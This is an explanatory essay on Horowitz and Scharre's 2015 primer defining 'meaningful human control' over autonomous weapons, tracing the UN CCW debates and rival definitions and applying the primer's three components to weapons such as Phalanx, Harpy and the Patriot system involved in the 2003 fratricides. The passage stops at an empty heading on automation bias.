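# Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 Primer on Meaningful Human Control of Weapons

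## The paper and the debate it entered

Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) is a 16-page working paper about a phrase. "Meaningful human control" is a proposed standard for how far humans must govern the use of weapons, and by early 2015 diplomats at the United Nations had been discussing it for about a year without agreeing on what it meant. The primer, to use the word in the paper's subtitle, offers a definition with three components:

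1. The people who operate a weapon make informed and conscious decisions about using it.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the proper training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, released Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's primer on 16 March 2015. Horowitz was then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre was a defence analyst at CNAS. The primer was the second working paper of CNAS's Ethical Autonomy project, which the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded. The first, Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had come out a month earlier. CNAS uses working papers to circulate preliminary findings, and Horowitz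 and Scharre described the primer as one more step in a continuing discussion, with a final report to follow late in the year.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) defined the term in much the same way in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, a brief for diplomats. To "engage" a target is to attack it, but the definition depends mostly on "select". The armed drones of 2015 fell outside the definition because a person decided what they fired at. So did homing missiles, which steer themselves towards a target a person has already chosen.

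Specialists often describe the human's role in relation to a "loop" of decisions. Scharre and Horowitz explain that a human is "in the loop" when the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for human input. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. By 2015, at least 30 countries had human-supervised defensive systems. These engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves, because a person would be too slow, while an operator watches and can switch them off. Any standard for human control has to account for these systems, which fit the definition of an autonomous weapon because they select and engage targets, yet had caused little controversy.

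There was no internationally agreed definition, however, and Scharre and Horowitz traced part of the confusion to the word "autonomy". People use it for the relationship between human and machine, for the complexity of the machine, and for the kind of task the machine performs, and these vary independently. A landmine and a toaster are equally simple and both run with the human out of the loop, but they perform different tasks. After a week of talks, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) observed that diplomats also had different things in mind, with some picturing a missile with better sensors and a wider search area and others a thinking machine with human-level cognition.

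### The forum and the law

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that bans or restricts weapons thought to cause unnecessary suffering or to have indiscriminate effects. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) explains that the main text contains general rules, five protocols contain the specific prohibitions and restrictions, and the parties can negotiate further protocols as new weapons appear. The treaty had 120 parties in April 2015. States that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons hoped for a sixth protocol.

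The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, even a proposal to meet again. The rule also favours language loose enough for governments with different aims to accept. The meetings of 2014 and 2015 were informal meetings of experts with a mandate to discuss the subject, not to negotiate, and the chair reported on them in a personal capacity.

Whatever the CCW decides, the law of war (international humanitarian law) already binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon in an armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires an attacker to distinguish between civilians and combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take steps to minimise civilian casualties. Horowitz and Scharre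 list these with military necessity and the rule against weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and they assume that all of them apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other.

Proportionality is difficult for machines to judge because no formula gives the point at which harm becomes excessive. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaigning group Article 36, is the paper in which the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared. It presents the balance as a moral judgment that individual human beings must make, and notes that lawyers and governments disagree even about which factors belong on either side. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a provision that shares the group's name, states must also review new weapons for compliance with international law.

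None of these rules mentions autonomy. The U.S. delegation stressed in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) that no specific provision of the law of war prohibits or restricts autonomous functions in weapons. The campaign group Article 36 had conceded two years earlier that existing law contained no explicit ban and no explicit requirement of meaningful human control. The delegation thought weapons reviews and the existing rules could handle the matter, while the campaigners wanted a new treaty.

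### From British policy to the United Nations

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls to prevent harm from weapons, wrote a 2013 paper in response to a contradiction in British policy. On 26 March of that year, Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a human supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be legal if the system properly assessed the law-of-war principles.

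The minister's promise and the doctrine note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 observed that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone rules out nothing. The group therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful" human control over individual attacks and to explain what that involved. It sketched its own requirements for information, action and accountability, and it also wanted Britain to support a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons.

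People were already talking about "human control" before this. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds the term in a 2010 statement by experts who met in Berlin and in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It credits Article 36 with the full phrase "meaningful human control". UNIDIR also noticed that the phrase became less specific as it spread. Article 36 had asked for control over *individual attacks*, but others used the phrase without specifying whether humans should control the weapon system, certain critical functions, or each attack. These are quite different demands. For example, an officer who can switch an air-defence battery on and off has some control over the system without deciding on any single shot.

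The phrase reached the CCW quickly. Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for delegates in November 2013, the month the parties agreed to take up autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2014) updated it for the first meeting of experts, in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. According to Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, Austria, Germany and Sweden argued there that delegating lethal force to a machine was ethically unacceptable and emphasised the need for meaningful human control. The Czech Republic saw possible gains from autonomous weapons, since machines that exceeded human abilities might reduce losses and collateral damage. Many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, and others asked for more work on it. By the end of the meeting it was a major theme of the debate but still had no definition. In November 2014 the parties agreed to a second meeting. Russia had expressed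 serious doubts about continuing but did not block the decision.

Horowitz and Scharre worried about the use of "meaningful human control" without a definition. At best, they wrote, the undefined phrase would move the argument along to the question "what is meaningful?" It might also seem to resolve the problem while remaining "an empty platitude" with no common meaning. At worst, states would build the undefined term into international discussions and make flawed policy choices as a result.

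The term's ambiguity meant that people could endorse it while expecting different results. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban, treated a requirement of meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban, with the first stated as a positive obligation and the second as a negative one. A government that believed its weapons were already under adequate control could endorse the same words and expect to change nothing.

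UNIDIR thought meaningful human control might not need a precise definition, since the law of war has long worked with terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that the treaties leave undefined. But its disagreement with the primer is smaller than it looks, because UNIDIR accepted a loose phrase only for organising a discussion. If states wanted to base an international norm on the phrase, they would first need a shared understanding of how such control works in practice, and the primer was written to propose one.

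### Geneva, April 2015

The second meeting of experts ran from 13 to 17 April 2015, a month after the primer appeared. The think tank CNAS had held a workshop on meaningful human control in Washington the previous December. For the meeting, it produced a four-page guide for delegates, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), with the three components in a box headed "What is 'Meaningful Human Control'?" Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) records that Scharre and Horowitz also addressed the meeting as invited experts, Scharre on the first day, on technical issues, and Horowitz on the fourth.

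On 15 April, CNAS presented the components to the meeting in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). The wording was nearly the same as the primer's, except that the third component now specified testing "in a realistic operating environment". But the statement made a more modest claim than the primer. It offered the components as a description of how humans control existing weapons, to help states see what might be different about future ones. CNAS explicitly declined to say whether the concept was useful or necessary, or whether the CCW should adopt it.

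CNAS presents the components differently in its delegates' guide and its statement, so it matters which one is cited. The delegates' guide defines meaningful human control by these components and calls them standards. The statement presents them as a finding about present practice, which does not by itself oblige anyone to hold future weapons to the same standard. The statement also refers to control over weapons "that are not autonomous", although the primer's examples include the human-supervised defensive systems.

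Human Rights Watch (2015), a founding member of the Campaign, counted nearly two-thirds of the government statements on the meeting's opening morning as citing the need for meaningful human control. Wareham's detailed record gives a lower figure for the whole opening debate, with 18 of the 32 countries that spoke (56 per cent) expressing interest in the concept. In her summary, she reaches two-thirds by including states that spoke of "effective" or "adequate" control. Both counts come from advocates of a ban, and interest is weaker than endorsement. China warned the meeting against assuming that states which had not spoken were in favour.

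Ireland called the concept critical, and Poland thought it could be a starting point for national strategies. France found it too vague and suggested predictability as a more promising approach. India had been sceptical since the previous year and said its doubts had grown. Switzerland was one of the 18 interested states, but it said that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" have no meaning by themselves and need a clearly identified goal. Pakistan, one of the few states calling for an outright ban, said it was as confused by the phrase as India was, so a government's scepticism about the wording evidently did not indicate its view of the weapons.

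The United States had its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a Defense Department directive aims to ensure. Michael Meier, the State Department official who led the delegation, cited the directive in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), after saying that it was premature to determine where the discussions should lead. Two days later, according to Wareham, the delegation criticised meaningful human control directly, saying that it could be phrased ambiguously or read so narrowly that it missed much of what humans do. Wareham worked partly from campaigners' notes, but an American text from the following year supports her account. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the U.S. Delegation recalled its earlier doubts about the phrase and explained that the relationship between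 human and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, well beyond the decision to engage a target.

The dispute was therefore about the word "control" as well as the word "meaningful". Article 36 wanted a person in control of each attack. In the American view, the judgment of the people who design, test and approve a weapon counts, as well as that of the commander who decides to use it. Israel similarly argued that autonomous weapons would not make their own decisions and would operate as humans had designed and programmed them to.

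On the last day, CNAS told the meeting that it had heard no member suggest that force needs no human control, and that most seemed to want that control to have some necessary quality, though they preferred different adjectives for it. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, also reported widespread agreement that week that controlling autonomous weapons was important, but no consensus on how to do it. The parties returned to the subject in November and decided to hold a third meeting of experts in April 2016, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015).

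## How the paper builds its definition

Horowitz and Scharre based their definition on what advocates of meaningful human control had written about it and on how militaries already use weapons. They drew the problems a definition had to solve from the advocates' statements and used military practice to set limits on what it could require. Most of the definition's content also came from military practice.

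### What the term is for

Before defining meaningful human control, Horowitz and Scharre ask what it would add to the law of war, and they describe two schools of thought. Members of the first think it adds no new requirement. They see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the existing rules, which are the same whether a soldier strikes a blow by hand or sends out an autonomous weapon. Members of the second school, which the paper calls "maximalist", think the existing rules are necessary but insufficient. They see meaningful human control as a separate principle of the law of war, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Some maximalists think it has always been an implicit principle, which nobody needed to state while all force involved direct human control.

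Article 36 had made a similar argument in 2013. In its view, the law of war has force because people who are free to break the rules repeatedly choose to follow them. A machine does not choose in this sense, and hardly anyone would want to deploy one that could, so letting machines make legal judgments would change the nature of the law.

The schools would disagree about a hypothetical autonomous weapon that could satisfy every rule of the law of war with no human choosing its targets. The first school would have no reason to call it illegal, while maximalists would outlaw it if it lacked meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain with such a weapon and find three concerns in the literature.

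The chief concern is the accountability gap. A weapon that complies with the law whenever it works properly could still strike the wrong target after a failure. People developed, tested and deployed it, but none of them chose that target, so there may be nobody to hold accountable. Another concern is moral responsibility. Machines are not moral agents, so an autonomous weapon remains a tool only as long as some human is morally responsible for what it does. Some writers add that humans ought to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage even if a machine could do so lawfully, because the judgment is a moral one. The last concern is controllability. Armed forces generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but their tolerance for risk varies, and they might accept less control for fear of falling behind a rival. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could also attack many wrong targets.

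Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between the schools and ask only that a definition address all three concerns. They are not completely neutral, though, because they write in the introduction that the concept should fundamentally help ensure that the use of weapons complies with international law, which is how the first school understands the concept's purpose.

### Limits on a definition

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition of meaningful human control should not rule out weapons that militaries now use without controversy, some of which make civilian casualties less likely. They think states would probably not adopt a definition that ruled out many of these weapons. They also think it would probably fail to capture whatever is new about autonomy, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots worries mainly about future weapons.

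The first reason is a prediction about governments, which is plausible in a forum that decides by consensus. The second reason shows that a definition has failed to single out autonomy, but it doesn't settle whether people have adequate control over today's weapons.

The definition must also work on land, in the air and at sea. A rule written for soldiers storming a building may be useless for aircraft attacking an enemy formation. And the definition must reflect how people really make decisions in battle, or the militaries whose support it needs will oppose it.

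### The rival definitions

Horowitz and Scharre work out what "meaningful" adds to "human control" by considering what it excludes. They describe a person who sits in a room under instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, which fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon every time but hardly controls it. Their opposite extreme is someone who kills an enemy with a sword or bare hands. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already used a version of the light bulb example to show that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, adds that such a person would probably become a legal and moral scapegoat.

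Two groups had already proposed requirements for the cases in between. Article 36 listed three. The operator and the planners of an attack need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object is proposed as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcomes. The group left this list open to additions.

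The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts that seeks limits on military robots, gave the CCW a stricter list of requirements in May 2014. The commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to respond if anything there has changed since the planning. The commander must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely incidental harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

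Horowitz and Scharre reject full awareness and the power to abort as requirements. Humans have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a thrown rock cannot be called back. Scharre had already made the argument about the catapult in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014). He objected in particular that ICRAC called these *minimum* standards, although many weapons that nobody opposes would fail them. Crootof agrees and adds that a strict reading could lead a commander to use a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition, putting both the crew and civilians at greater risk.

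The catapult is a good argument against requiring "full" awareness for every weapon, but the rock is a weaker argument against requiring a power to abort, because it lands within seconds and little can change in that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), discuss the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. In that time, civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. So the rock shows that some weapons are acceptable without an abort mechanism, but not whether a weapon like the Harpy needs one. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), keep a softer form of the requirement, a potential for "timely intervention", where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days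 and the intervention may come from another machine.

Horowitz and Scharre keep the idea of informed human action from both lists. The person with the button acts, but has no information about the context or the consequences. To avoid setting the necessary amount of information arbitrarily, they look at how militaries fight now.

### Control in five settings

Horowitz and Scharre first consider a ground attack in which a commander sends a squad into a building to kill enemy combatants. Senior officers may have had time to think about the orders, but a soldier who enters a room may have only a fraction of a second to decide whether the person inside is a civilian.

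In air-to-air combat, a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. If the enemy aircraft is beyond visual range, the pilot knows about it only through sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot's control meaningful. Unlike the person with the button, the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate.

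In air attacks on ground targets, the division of responsibility depends on the mission. For a fixed target planned in advance, lawyers, staff and commanders authorise the strike, and the pilot may have no part in choosing the target. If a threat emerges during the mission, the pilot may have to decide alone and quickly. When aircraft support troops, the main responsibility may lie with a qualified controller on the ground. At sea, commanders who launch missiles or torpedoes rely heavily on computers to find and identify targets, especially beyond visual range.

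Human-supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries have, are the most automated of the five settings because nobody pushes a button for each target. People control these systems by setting their rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and monitoring them so that they can turn them off if the context is no longer appropriate.

The time available, the source of the information and the person who decides vary across the settings. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that in every setting, someone makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon and has enough information to ensure that the action is lawful.

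The survey is thin evidence for this conclusion. It describes typical engagements in a paragraph or two each and does not examine what the operators knew in any actual engagement. A footnote elsewhere in the primer even cites the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as a real example of the accountability gap. The survey also leaves out the most difficult existing weapons. In 2014 Scharre had named the Harpy and a Russian torpedo mine as two rare weapons that already selected their own targets with the human out of the loop. Checking whether the two features hold for them would have been useful.

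### From the survey to the three components

The two features became the first two components. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" information. They consider information adequate if it lets people make an informed decision about the lawfulness of their own action, so each person does not need all the information. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target, for example, may rely on the people who selected it, who remain responsible for the selection.

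Article 36 made accountability a separate requirement, but Horowitz and Scharre treat it as a consequence. In their view, people who decide consciously and with sufficient information are responsible for their actions and therefore accountable for them.

The third component answers the concern about controllability, and the survey supports it only in part. Operators cannot recall a "fire and forget" missile, but training has taught them how it will behave and what its limitations are, so they can use it appropriately. For the rest, Horowitz and Scharre use two documents. UNIDIR had pointed to the predictability of a weapon, the operator's understanding of it, geographic and time limits on its use, and its mobility. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons has a longer list of safeguards:

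- safety mechanisms in hardware and software
- tests in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt
- an interface that trained operators can understand
- clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions
- time constraints on operation
- protection against tampering and cyberattack
- training for operators, and doctrine for the weapon's use

Horowitz and Scharre condense all this into a requirement that design, testing and training ensure effective control. Their wording drops the limits on time and area, although Article 36 had called the size of the target area and the length of the time window important determinants of human control. "Effective control" can include such limits, but readers who know only the three components may not think of them.

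| | Article 36 | ICRAC | Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate, on the target, the mission and the weapon's effects | Full awareness of the target area, including changes since planning | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful |
| Human role | A positive action starts the attack | Active mental participation, with time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision |
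| Power to abort | Not on the list | Required | Rejected as a general requirement |
| Accountability | For the outcomes of the attack | Not on the list | Follows from the first two components |
| Design, testing and training | Not on the list | Not on the list | Required |

### Present practice as the baseline

The definition depends on the premise that people in the five settings have meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre identify what the settings have in common and call it essential, so if control in one of them is inadequate, they have made present practice a standard when it should not be one. Their main support for the premise is that the weapons in these settings have caused little controversy.

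Article 36 also wanted to start from existing weapons, but it expected states to explain in detail how they control those weapons. Its example was the sensor-fused weapon, which searches an area for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus might also match, and neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects these weapons could mistake for targets. Without that information, the group found it difficult to accept that users were fully applying the law.

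Amoroso and Tamburrini add the case of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that its own users had doubts about. An early version could only search for targets on its own. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human select the target with a laser. A lack of public controversy is therefore weak evidence that people have enough control over a weapon.

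Practice also changes. Article 36 warned that claims about better sensors and software could lead states to let weapons operate over ever wider areas for longer periods, gradually weakening what counts as meaningful control. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape future expectations. The primer's text supports a partial reply, because the second component refers to the law, which does not become looser just because weapons improve.

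Roff and Moyes doubt that the law is firm enough for this, because the word "attack" has no fixed boundaries. An autonomous weapon might strike widely scattered objects in what its users call a single attack, and one human judgment would then cover all of them. They want a requirement of meaningful human control partly to stop the term from being stretched this way.

Even someone who accepts the defensive systems need not accept a definition loose enough to fit them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), cite the primer for the danger of banning weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. This was a report for ICRAC, the organisation whose definition Horowitz and Scharre had criticised on exactly this ground. But Amoroso and Tamburrini respond with a strict general rule and a list of exceptions. They distinguish five levels of control:

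1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

The first two levels are the default, and states may agree on lower levels for particular weapons and uses. Defences against incoming shells and missiles could operate at the fourth level, but the fifth is incompatible with meaningful human control. This approach has an advantage over the primer's because it permits accepted defensive systems without lowering the standard for other weapons. However, it is diplomatically difficult because every exception needs international agreement.

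### Vagueness, accountability and dignity

Horowitz and Scharre complained that leaving "meaningful human control" undefined only shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means. Crootof makes a similar point about the components of their definition, saying that states will now argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training". Crootof still considers this progress, and thinks that vague terms can help states agree on a principle and work out the details later. The one fixed condition is that no interpretation of human control may undermine distinction, proportionality or precautions. The second component easily meets this condition because its standard is lawfulness.

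A case described by Crootof poses a harder problem for the primer. Crootof uses it against Human Rights Watch, which had argued that an obligation of meaningful human control would avoid the accountability gap. An operator with sufficient information and training makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested and largely predictable autonomous weapon, which then unexpectedly commits a serious violation of the law of war. All three components of the primer's definition are present, but nobody acted wilfully, as international criminal law requires for liability. Article 36 wanted people to be accountable for the outcomes of an attack, while Horowitz and Scharre make each person accountable for his or her own actions. Since everyone in this case acted properly, the primer's wording does not close the gap.

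Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", which would recognise the fault of states and compensate victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that payments by a state cannot replace the punishment of individuals, and they want human control strict enough to preserve individual criminal responsibility. Horowitz and Scharre write that their standard would "help ensure" accountability, and that exactly how to ensure it in different scenarios needs further research.

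The objection from human dignity applies even when a weapon works perfectly and breaks no law. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that decisions about people's lives must come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. They quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful that no one really decides whether the target should live or die when an autonomous weapon launches an attack. Horowitz and Scharre come close to this objection when they discuss moral responsibility, and a footnote mentions an argument from dignity by the philosopher Peter Asaro. But they then say that having enough information to assess lawfulness ensures moral responsibility. This identifies someone responsible for using the weapon but does not require anyone to have made a decision about the person it kills. The omission is easy to miss because, in the only setting in the survey where nobody approves individual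 targets, most of the targets are missiles and rockets.

The maximalists' hypothetical weapon shows the same omission. If a properly trained commander knew that the weapon reliably complied with the law and consciously decided to deploy it, all three components could be present. A maximalist who wants a human to decide on each attack would still object. The definition therefore suits the first school better, although Horowitz and Scharre expressly leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle, at what level of decision-making it should apply, and even whether it is the right concept. In *Defining "Meaningful Human Control" Over Autonomous Weapons*, their summary of the primer for the legal website Just Security, they call the components "merely a starting point". A maximalist could accept all three and add a fourth, such as a human decision before any attack that may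 kill people.

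## Judging a weapon against the three components

Horowitz and Scharre left open the level of decision-making at which humans need control, so anyone who applies the three components must settle that first. They mention three levels. A senior commander exercises control by setting the rules of engagement, which tell troops when and against whom they may use force. A lower-level commander exercises it by ordering an attack on a particular target. Designers exercise it by building a weapon that people can use lawfully.

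Whether humans have meaningful control of a weapon can depend on the level at which it is judged. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to hunt enemy bombers, and it shoots down four in an afternoon. Humans have control at the level of design if tests showed that the aircraft can tell bombers from everything else that flies. They have control at the level of the rules of engagement if a commander had good grounds to treat any enemy bomber in that area as a lawful target. Control is doubtful at the level of the individual attack because nobody decided to attack the fourth bomber.

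Article 36 calls for meaningful human control over each individual attack. It accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but says control is no longer meaningful if a weapon undertakes multiple attacks that each require "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". An assessor who judges control at this level still has to decide whether striking the four bombers was one attack or four. One decision could reasonably cover them all if they crossed the border in formation, but if the aircraft found them hours apart, over different towns, the relevant facts would have changed each time.

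The primer's wording slightly narrows the choice of level at which to judge control, because people must know enough to ensure the lawfulness of "the action they are taking". A commander who releases a weapon for six hours takes one action, but whether it is lawful depends on everything the weapon may do in that time. On this reading, judging control at a higher level increases the information a person needs, because the commander has to foresee what someone closer to the attack could observe.

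Once the level is chosen, the assessor can examine the three components one by one. The information must be good enough to judge whether the attack is lawful up to the last moment the weapon might strike, not only at launch.

### Four weapons and the moment of launch

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) describes four weapons that make good test cases. Horowitz had by then worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons. In the article, he defends the directive's standard of human judgment, which he explains as an informed human decision before the use of force. That standard is close to the primer's first component.

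The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships at close range since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use and the operator's decision to switch modes. The operator also knows a good deal, since the ship is under attack and the gun defends only the space around it. The main danger is that a friendly or civilian aircraft strays into that space, so safety depends heavily on the crew watching continuously and knowing when to switch the gun off.

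In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, doubts that anyone can reliably separate defensive weapons like this from offensive ones. Cook imagines a system that responds to a rocket attack by firing at the launchers, even if they are in another country. Like Human Rights Watch, Cook treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if it acts too fast for the supervisor to intervene.

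Horowitz's next example is an air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. After a commander has authorised force, an operator launches the missile, which then uses a computer-vision algorithm to search for a target. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz compares it to the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and sees only one difference, which is that the new missile has a smarter seeker.

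The comparison works for the decision to launch but not for the choice of target. Cook describes the AIM-120 as pursuing the aircraft that the crew designated, whereas an algorithm selects the new missile's target. To fire the new missile lawfully, a pilot must know that any aircraft the algorithm might select in that airspace is a lawful target. This may be possible over a battle zone with no civilian traffic or friendly aircraft ahead. Article 36 would still object, because it wants the operator to know why a specific object has become a target, and no human would know why the algorithm selected a particular aircraft.

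The case for the bomber-hunting aircraft depends even more on judging control at launch. A commander authorises the mission, and the aircraft fires at bombers as it identifies them. Horowitz holds the commander accountable for the results and assumes that the Pentagon's testing has shown that the software targets the right aircraft. Bombers suit such testing because few civilian objects resemble them. But testing whether the software recognises bombers does not show what will be below one when it falls. A ban advocate would want a human to consider that before each attack.

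Horowitz is much more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. He expects it to need extensive human oversight and a narrow set of missions. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to reconcile autonomy with accountability. In a town, a commander cannot know in advance who will be in the street, so a decision made at launch cannot ensure that the attack will be lawful.

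Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, agrees that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon and authorised fire on a position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was there. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately acknowledged responsibility for the decision to the commander. The example illustrates accountability, but it does not show that human judgment prevents such errors.

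### A weapon that searches for hours

Sufficient information is the hardest of the three components for the Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting weapon, to meet. Cook, following Scharre, gives its endurance as two and a half hours, while Amoroso and Tamburrini give nine. The operator consciously decides to launch it, and it may be very reliable at finding radars, but the operator's knowledge of the area becomes less accurate with every hour. Testing does not solve this problem, because a weapon can recognise a radar perfectly without detecting the people beside it.

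The operator can compensate by choosing an area where civilians are unlikely to arrive, or by limiting the search to the period for which the information is good. The table compares the five weapons on the assumption that the crews are well trained.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Control judged at launch or activation | Control judged at each attack | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Operator switches modes, then supervises | Present | Arguable, as the supervisor has only seconds | Training |
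| AI-guided missile | Operator launches | Present if the airspace is known | Doubtful, as the missile finds the target | Information |
| Bomber-hunting aircraft | Commander authorises the mission | Present if the tests are convincing | Absent for later, separate attacks | Testing |
| Autonomous tank in a town | Commander authorises the mission | Absent | Absent unless a human approves targets | Information and testing |
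| Harpy | Operator launches | Depends on the area and the duration | Absent | Information |

### The Patriot shootdowns

Control can also fail when a human is present and can intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so almost one in five hit an allied aircraft.

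The Army Research Laboratory began studying the incidents in early 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Vane was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory's report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), attributes the shootdowns to track misclassification, meaning the system misidentified what its radar was following. Most of the report explains why human supervisors fail to catch such errors.

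Automation had turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors, and people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention. Even highly motivated operators struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little is happening. They lose track of the situation, and their manual skills decay. Greater reliability can make these problems worse, because operators who have never seen a system fail stop checking it.

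Hawley and colleagues conclude that automation often increases the need for training. Crews have to learn both the manual and automatic modes, and know how reliable the system is, why it fails and in what conditions. Simulators can prepare them only for faults that somebody has anticipated. These conclusions come largely from earlier research on automation in fields such as aviation and industrial control, so they explain the crews' behaviour but aren't based on measurements of it. In a 2017 report for CNAS, Hawley wrote more bluntly that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

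The Patriot crews were also in no position to question their sensor data. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2005 Defense Science Board report on the assumptions behind the system's automatic operation. Automation would have made more sense against heavy missile attacks, but the coalition soon controlled the air, which changed what was flying overhead. The primer expects a crew to be able to switch the system off when the context changes, but the crew can do so only if it notices the change.

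In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding instead attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* puts more weight on the organisation, comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show how training and policy affect operators' reliance on automation. Hawley's and Ding's explanations both fall under the primer's third component, but an assessor would check Hawley's by inspecting the crew's training and Ding's by looking for evidence that future users helped to shape and test the software.

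### Experiments on automation bias

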